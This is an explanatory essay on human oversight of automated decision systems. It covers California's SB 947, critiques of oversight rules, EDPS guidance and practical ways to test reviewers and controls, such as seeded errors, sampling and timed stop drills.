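California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system for discipline or dismissal. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

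The law doesn't define "primarily" or "solely". In *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, which discusses earlier wording, Fisher Phillips complained that nothing showed employers how to tell the two apart. The duty to corroborate does at least make it harder to avoid the ban by having someone click to approve a decision without reviewing it.

The law allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output, or with other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, an employee's work or witness interviews, which can include online customer reviews. If software flags a waiter for bad ratings, a manager could perhaps confirm the flag by reading the reviews that came with those ratings.

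An earlier version of the bill went further and would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation," according to the California Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that employees can now request a description of the data about them instead of a copy of the past 12 months of data. Lawmakers also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to deactivation, so app drivers who work as independent contractors may get no protection.

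Under the final law, an employer still may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that names a human contact. If someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This would have helped the patients who couldn't prove that Cigna's software had handled their claims.

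The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that broke the law in 300 dismissals would owe $150,000 if each counted as one violation. A large company might find that cheaper than hiring enough people to investigate properly, although courts can order other remedies.

### Two managers, one detour

A delivery platform's software might flag a courier for fraud because he rode three kilometres further than seemed necessary, when he did so to avoid a bridge the city had closed that morning.

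At one branch, the software suspends the courier at once. The manager there sees only a dashboard, which shows on Friday that the week's suspensions stayed below 1% of couriers. At another branch, the manager receives the flag first. He opens the same location data the software used, sees the extra three kilometres and clicks "confirm". The table is based on the assumption that each law covers the courier.

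| Test | Manager with only a dashboard | Manager who checks the same data |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so unlawful unless an exception applies | Doubtful; depends on whether he weighs the case and can reject the flag |
| British law | No meaningful involvement, but possibly lawful with safeguards | Doubtful if he confirms flags as a matter of routine |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not enough unless she can also interpret outputs and step in | Can reverse single outputs, but may miss patterns |
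| Platform Work Directive | Fails, because no human took the decision | Probably passes on who decided, if he has real authority; the platform has other duties too |
| SB 947 | Fails, because the employer relied solely on the software | Probably passes |

Checking the system's own data can reveal some errors. If the software had mixed up two couriers' routes, the second manager might notice that the journey started on the wrong side of town. But the location data will show the same detour however often he looks at it, and he can't find out about the bridge unless he opens a traffic map or asks the courier. His check confirms the distance travelled but not the alleged fraud.

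A five-minute phone call would help the courier more than a second look at the route. But if the platform gives the manager 15 seconds for each flag, he doesn't have time to phone, even though the rules let him reject the flag.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can make things worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies, some of which restrict solely automated decisions while others require human discretion or meaningful human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that relying on them anyway gives governments and software companies a reason to use flawed algorithms, because everyone can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

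The experiments on automation bias and on biased hiring recommendations support the first step, though some judges improved on the software. The second step is harder to test, because nobody knows how many bad systems an organisation would have rejected without the promise of a human check. SB 947 shows how it could happen, since the notice to a dismissed employee must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. That statement could be true of the manager who looked twice at the same detour, and it might persuade the courier that arguing is pointless.

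Green wants the organisation to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. If tests showed that reviewers catch one error in ten, the body couldn't present their review as a serious safeguard.

The existing rules are still useful despite his criticism. Without Article 22, the French drivers would have had a much weaker case. The rule works best against a company that has no human reviewers, because a regulator can establish that fairly easily. It works less well when a company hires reviewers but gives them too little time.

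### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, such as the reviewer, even if that person had little control. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the human protects the technology and the company behind it.

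In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. The case is difficult because the driver bore some responsibility, but American investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The legal tests in this section put most of the formal liability on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the staff who maintained its software, and SB 947 penalises employers. But a company can still blame its reviewers internally. If a newspaper reports the courier's story, the platform may discipline the manager who clicked "confirm" and keep the 15-second target. A record of how much time and information he had would make it harder to blame him alone.

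### The European supervisor's answer

The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts much of this criticism but still supports human oversight. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is a stricter test than whether a person took part, because someone can study every file and still make the results worse. The paper doesn't claim to interpret the law, so a company couldn't be fined merely for falling short of its definition.

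It adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer and puts much of the duty to create them on the organisation, which should give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and protection from reprisals. It also warns that companies may neglect testing because they expect people to catch the errors, which supports Green's argument.

Poland's employment service shows that staff can have the right to override an algorithm without being free to use it. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change a person's group, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

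Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how targets can undermine required human checks. From 2016 to 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

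When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should design its safeguards as if the software were acting alone. At the second branch, this would mean testing the fraud flags as carefully as if they suspended couriers automatically, and no longer accepting the manager's click as an excuse for a poor flag.

### Why let people contest decisions?

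Even a conscientious reviewer knows only what is on her screen, while the courier knows about the bridge, cares about the outcome and will take time to explain. This is the best practical argument for a right to contest automated decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues more broadly that people need this right for significant AI decisions, alongside rules for the systems themselves.

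A person can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the platform tells the courier only that he "broke the fraud policy", he may never think to mention the bridge. If it shows him the route and the three extra kilometres, he can easily explain them.

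Contesting a decision has its own weaknesses. It comes after the harm, and a courier without savings may take another job before the two weeks are up. Many people won't try, as the low appeal rate Cigna expected suggests. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents in a 2026 survey didn't know they had a right to human intervention. People who do complain may be better educated or more confident than the rest, so a company that corrects only contested decisions could treat its quieter workers worse.

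Somebody therefore has to use a successful challenge to look for other mistakes. Once the courier has shown that the bridge was closed, the platform can search for everyone else its software flagged near the river that morning and restore their accounts without waiting for complaints.

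## How can an organisation test its controls?

The platform fixes one failure when it restores the accounts of other couriers who met the closed bridge, but it still doesn't know how many other bad flags its managers confirm. *Humanwashing* advises anyone told that a system has a "human in the loop" to ask what effect that person has and whether there is evidence of it. An organisation can produce much of that evidence itself.

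### Start with the harm

The first step is to describe the harm precisely enough that a stranger could count the cases. "Keep refunds fair" is too vague. "No honest customer waits more than a week for a refund that the engine wrongly refused" is better, because someone can sample refusals, find out which customers were honest and check the dates.

The organisation then lists who can stop the harm and adds up how long it takes for someone to notice it, for someone with authority to decide what to do, and for the decision to take effect. The total has to be shorter than the time before the harm becomes hard to undo.

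If the refund engine doubles every payment, the retailer loses about £27,000 an hour. Even a 45-minute response costs £20,000, so a faster stop button would help. The lamp fault is less urgent, since the retailer can still pay a customer a few days late. The manager could correct it in minutes but may not notice it for months, and a faster stop button would not change that.

The retailer can then measure how often its staff detect wrong decisions, whether they correct them in time, and whether they repair the harm to everyone affected.

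### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. At the refund desk, an employee outside the review team could take an old claim for a lamp that the warehouse inspector found broken. She could then change the customer's name, attach a refusal from the engine and add the claim to the queue. The software blocks any letter or payment. A reviewer who reverses the refusal has caught the error.

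Airports have tested their baggage screening this way for years. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into typically 1–4% of the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer (a "screener") presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether the item was projected.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

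But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A score of 90% on seeded errors therefore doesn't mean that someone catches 90% of real errors. The scores are better for comparing people or periods.

Comparing reviewers with one another reliably takes many seeds. In the airport data, it took an average of about 125 projections per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. It took 214 to reach 80%, the level Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the individual. If the retailer seeded 2.9% of files, the airport's target rate, a reviewer with 160 files a day would see four or five seeds a day and need about nine weeks of work to reach 214. The number for refunds could be quite different, because it depends on how much reviewers differ and how hard the seeds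 are.

Seeds can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed projected images to 83 screeners. In almost one in six images, the item lined up oddly with the rest of the bag, which made it easier to spot. But the effect on the airport's overall figures was small. Screeners missed 11.7% of projected items, and would have missed an estimated 12.8% without these giveaways.

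A more serious weakness is that seeds test only for mistakes somebody has thought of. Nobody at the retailer would have planted a run of refusals for one brand of lamp. The airport data didn't show how often screeners stopped harmless bags, so the retailer should also seed some correct decisions and count how many its reviewers overturn.

The same method can test a dashboard. An engineer could add the lamp fault to a copy of last month's data and show it to a manager from another department as if it were live. If she hasn't reported anything by the end of the replayed month, the screen needs another figure.

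### What does 30 out of 50 show?

Suppose the five reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 60%, but a different 50 would probably have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives a 95% interval of 46% to 74%. The Wilson method, a similar calculation that works better for small samples, gives 46% to 72%. So the share of such errors that the reviewers miss could be anywhere from under 30% to over 50%.

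The interval covers only luck. It depends on several assumptions:

- The seeds resemble the real errors that matter.
- Reviewers can't recognise them as tests.
- Each seed is a separate trial with the same chance of success.

The last assumption fails if, for example, five reviewers each saw ten seeds, and two reviewers missed all of theirs while the other three caught every one. The true interval for the team would then be wider, and the average catch rate would not match any individual reviewer's.

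Smaller samples give even less precise estimates. If a reviewer catches six of ten seeds, the interval for their catch rate is 31% to 83%, so the retailer shouldn't rank its staff on ten seeds each. If the team catches 35 of 50 next quarter, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of 29.

### Blind re-review

Seeds are invented cases with known answers, whereas a blind re-review uses real cases. A second person judges cases that a colleague has already approved, without seeing the engine's score or the colleague's decision. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar method, in which two people assess a case independently and at the same time. EDPS contrasts this with having a second person confirm or challenge the first person's decision, which can influence the second person's judgement.

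The retailer should mix in some refused claims, because a reviewer who knows that every file was approved may expect to approve them all. If she disagrees with 12 of 100 approvals, those 12 are not necessarily errors, because some claims have no single right answer and she may be wrong about others. A third person can decide the disputed cases. The retailer can also give her a few of the same files a month later to find out how often she disagrees with herself.

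The second reviewer works from the same file as the first. If the courier's record wrongly says that a parcel arrived, both may refuse the claim, and their agreement doesn't show that the refusal was correct. For a few cases, the re-review should therefore include evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the customer.

### No errors in 300 files

Now suppose an auditor picks 300 of the week's 112,000 refund payments at random and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong payments were *p*, the chance of a clean sample would be

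(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true error rate *p* is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit. Statisticians have a shortcut for estimating this limit, called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases in a clean sample. Here 1% would mean 160 wrong payments a day, worth £6,400.

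This calculation assumes that the auditor picked the payments at random and recognised every wrong one. If she caught only 60% of errors, as the reviewers did in the seeded test, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The result also applies only to that week, and a software update the following Monday could make it out of date.

It also gives no information about refusals. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends that samples include different kinds of outcome. This would help with the lamp fault, because a random sample of 200 claims contains about two of the lamp refusals, while a sample of 100 refusals contains about five.

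EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. At the retailer, that would mean checking 2,000 files a day, which would take 100 hours, more than twice what the whole team can do in a day. Estimating the overall error rate doesn't require that many files, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of files in it. A sample of 300 gives about as precise an estimate for a company with two million payments as for one with 112,000.

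In its 2025 paper, EDPS recommends checking more cases where the system is less confident. Some of the sample should still be random, because the system can also be wrong when its confidence is high. EDPS also points out that sampling happens too late to prevent the harm and does not immediately help people whose cases aren't picked.

### Sampling below the alert threshold

An alert system needs a different version of this test, because reviewers normally see only the cases it flags. Suppose the retailer's fraud check flags 1,000 of the day's 20,000 claims. The manager divides the other 19,000 into bands by score and takes 100 claims at random from each band over a month. Reviewers spend the usual 12 minutes on each claim, without knowing whether the software flagged it.

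| Band | Claims per day | False claims in a sample of 100 | Estimated false claims per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 12 | 240 |
| Lower | 5,000 | 3 | 150 |
| Lowest | 12,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 350 |

A review is worth its cost if at least one claim in ten is false, so these results suggest lowering the threshold to include the first band. But this would take 57 more reviewers, and the true share of false claims in that band could be between 7% and 20%. The manager should take a larger sample before hiring them.

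Most of the uncertainty is in the lowest band. It holds so many claims that even a very low rate of fraud could mean more false claims than in the first band, and a sample of 100 is too small to rule this out.

The whole exercise takes 60 hours of reviewers' time and can find only fraud that a review can reveal. It is also useful only if the organisation will act on the results. U.S. Bank instead stopped its tests because they kept finding suspicious activity.

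### Timed stop drills

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, recommends asking who has the authority to pause the system and how quickly they can do it. An organisation can measure how long this takes by running a drill. For example, an engineer might make a test copy of the refund engine start doubling payments at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, then record how long it takes until the last payment would have gone out.

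Perhaps it takes 20 minutes for someone to read the alert, 50 minutes to reach a manager who can stop payments, and five minutes to stop them. In a real fault, the retailer would have lost about £33,000, mostly while staff tried to reach the manager. The cheapest remedy is probably to let the night engineer stop payments herself. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and recommends that operators be able to use it without fear of reprisals.

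EDPS also recommends measuring operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide the slowest reaction, which matters most. If nine drills take five minutes each and the tenth takes four hours, the average is less than half an hour.

People may respond faster in a drill they expect, and the test copy may not behave like the live system. Stopping the live engine would be more realistic, but honest customers would have to wait for their money. A drill also can't show whether the engineer would dare to stop real payments, because nobody will blame her for stopping fake ones. To judge that, the retailer should look at what happened to the last person who stopped the engine and turned out to be wrong.

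A drill should also show whether staff stop a faulty system before they try to fix it. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair their router while it was still trading.

### Appeals and repair

Appeals show how well an organisation repairs its mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many it makes. If customers win 40 of 50 appeals, the engine may be refusing thousands of honest claims, or only people with very strong cases may be appealing. To find out which, the retailer can have the same appeal staff review a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. Using the same staff helps make the two groups comparable, because unusually generous reviewers will reverse more decisions in both.

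The organisation should also measure how long customers who win an appeal wait for their money, and what happens to everyone else with the same problem. Suppose the lamp fault lasts ten days and affects 2,000 customers. If 40 of them appeal and win, the retailer can truthfully report that it corrected every refusal successfully appealed, but it has helped only 2% of the customers affected. DLA Piper recommends changing the system after repeated successful appeals, as well as correcting the individual decisions.

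### Comparing sites or periods

Detection and speed matter only if they reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation needs to compare results with and without the control.

Suppose the retailer has two refund centres and installs a new screen at one of them. An auditor checks 1,000 refusals at each centre before the change and another 1,000 afterwards. Wrong refusals fall from 5% to 3% at the centre with the new screen and from 5% to 4% at the other. Because the other centre also improved, the screen's apparent effect is one percentage point rather than two. This estimate assumes that the two centres would have changed by the same amount without the screen. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a one-point difference.

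Managers also tend to introduce a control after a bad month, and the next month would often be better without it. Choosing the site or starting date at random avoids this problem. The car-parts retailer similarly chose at random which stores would ignore its merchants' overrides. If the control might prevent serious harm, the company can introduce it at every site in a random order, so that no site goes without it for long.

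### Why the easy numbers are weak

Most systems automatically record how long each review took, how often reviewers overrode the software and how many reviews they completed, but these figures are weak evidence on their own.

A reviewer who spends two seconds on a ten-page file can't have reviewed it adequately, because nobody can read that fast. But a review time of three minutes doesn't prove that the review was good, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The number of completed reviews shows only that the reviewer reached a decision each time.

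An override rate is hard to interpret unless the organisation knows how many of the system's decisions were wrong. Spanish police use software called VioGén to judge how much danger a person faces from domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers accepted its recommendations 95% of the time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm, which shows what they can do on their own.

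All three figures become less reliable if the retailer rewards reviewers for meeting them. A reviewer who needs a 5% override rate can reverse a few £5 refusals that nobody will question, and one who needs an average review time of three minutes can leave easy files open for longer.

Even a good test can lose its value when rewards depend on its results. The EDPS checklist recommends setting performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate. But if a manager's bonus depends on that rate, she has a reason to plant errors that are easy to find. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average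 score approaches 90%, and continuing with covert tests.

Someone outside the team should therefore choose the seeds, and the retailer should use the results mainly to improve the engine, the screen and the workload. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm.

### Which recommendations have evidence behind them?

EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves. It isn't a formal test of compliance, and it cites no trials of its own items. Some of the items have been the subject of research elsewhere:

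| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant simulated anomalies and record how people respond | The scores predicted detection of real items at one airport |
| Show the system's confidence in each output | No significant benefit on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined |
| Train staff with known failures | EDPS's 2025 paper cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias |
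| Set a maximum workload per shift | Indirect: airport screeners' detection fell with time under a high workload |
| Have a second person check high-stakes decisions independently | No trial cited in the checklist |
| Let operators stop the system without reprisals | No trial cited in the checklist |

A lack of trials isn't a reason to reject the last two, since an operator who can't stop a system clearly can't stop it in time. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a second reviewer doubles the number of errors it catches. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, but if they miss exactly the same errors, they still catch only 60%.

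Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who monitors a system, what they can see and how they can intervene. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is good evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced harm.

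The airport study is valuable because it checked the seeded test against a more realistic one. Anthropic also published the results of its test with planted dangerous commands, but it didn't compare them with what developers do in their own work. U.S. Bank's tests below the threshold became public only through a prosecution. A company has little reason to publish a detection rate of 60%, even though its customers would learn more from that figure than from a promise of human review.

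### Changing the control to fit the result

An organisation should use a hard block if harm is fast and someone can define it exactly. The drill showed that people would take 75 minutes to stop doubled refunds, but software can check before every payment that the refund doesn't exceed the price on the order. That check would stop the first doubled refund, while the retailer's daily ceiling would let £350,000 of overpayments through.

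No simple rule can determine whether a lamp broke in the post or in the customer's kitchen. Reviewers need more time for cases that depend on context like this, and the retailer can find out how much by repeating the seeded test with a different time limit. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in three minutes and 85% in ten, the retailer can estimate whether catching the extra errors is worth the extra wages. If they still catch 60% in ten minutes, the missing information probably isn't in the file, and a phone call would be a better use of the time.

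Reviewers who know what to look for may still miss more the longer they work. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, a study of airport screeners with a high workload found that their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. The retailer can check for this by comparing how many seeds its reviewers catch early and late in a shift. If they catch 75% in the first half and 45% in the second, they need fewer files. Unless the retailer hires more reviewers, some claims will then go unread, so it has to choose more carefully which ones need a person. It could also alternate reviews with other work. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

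The test may show that reviewers can't tell right decisions from wrong ones even with the full file and unlimited time. This is the most difficult result, because more staff or a better screen won't help. The retailer may still be able to judge the engine by later outcomes, such as the inspector's report on a returned lamp. If it can't do that either, nobody can know whether the engine works, and the retailer should stop using it for those decisions.

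Similarly, under the EDPS checklist, if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation shouldn't put it into use until it has dealt with those risks. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", so the organisation has to set its own limit before then, ideally before it spends money on the system.

An organisation can withdraw an automated system from only some of its decisions. The retailer might keep the engine for returned goods, which the inspector can test, and stop it from refusing claims for parcels that never arrived. An employee could investigate the expensive claims, and the retailer could pay the rest without investigating them.
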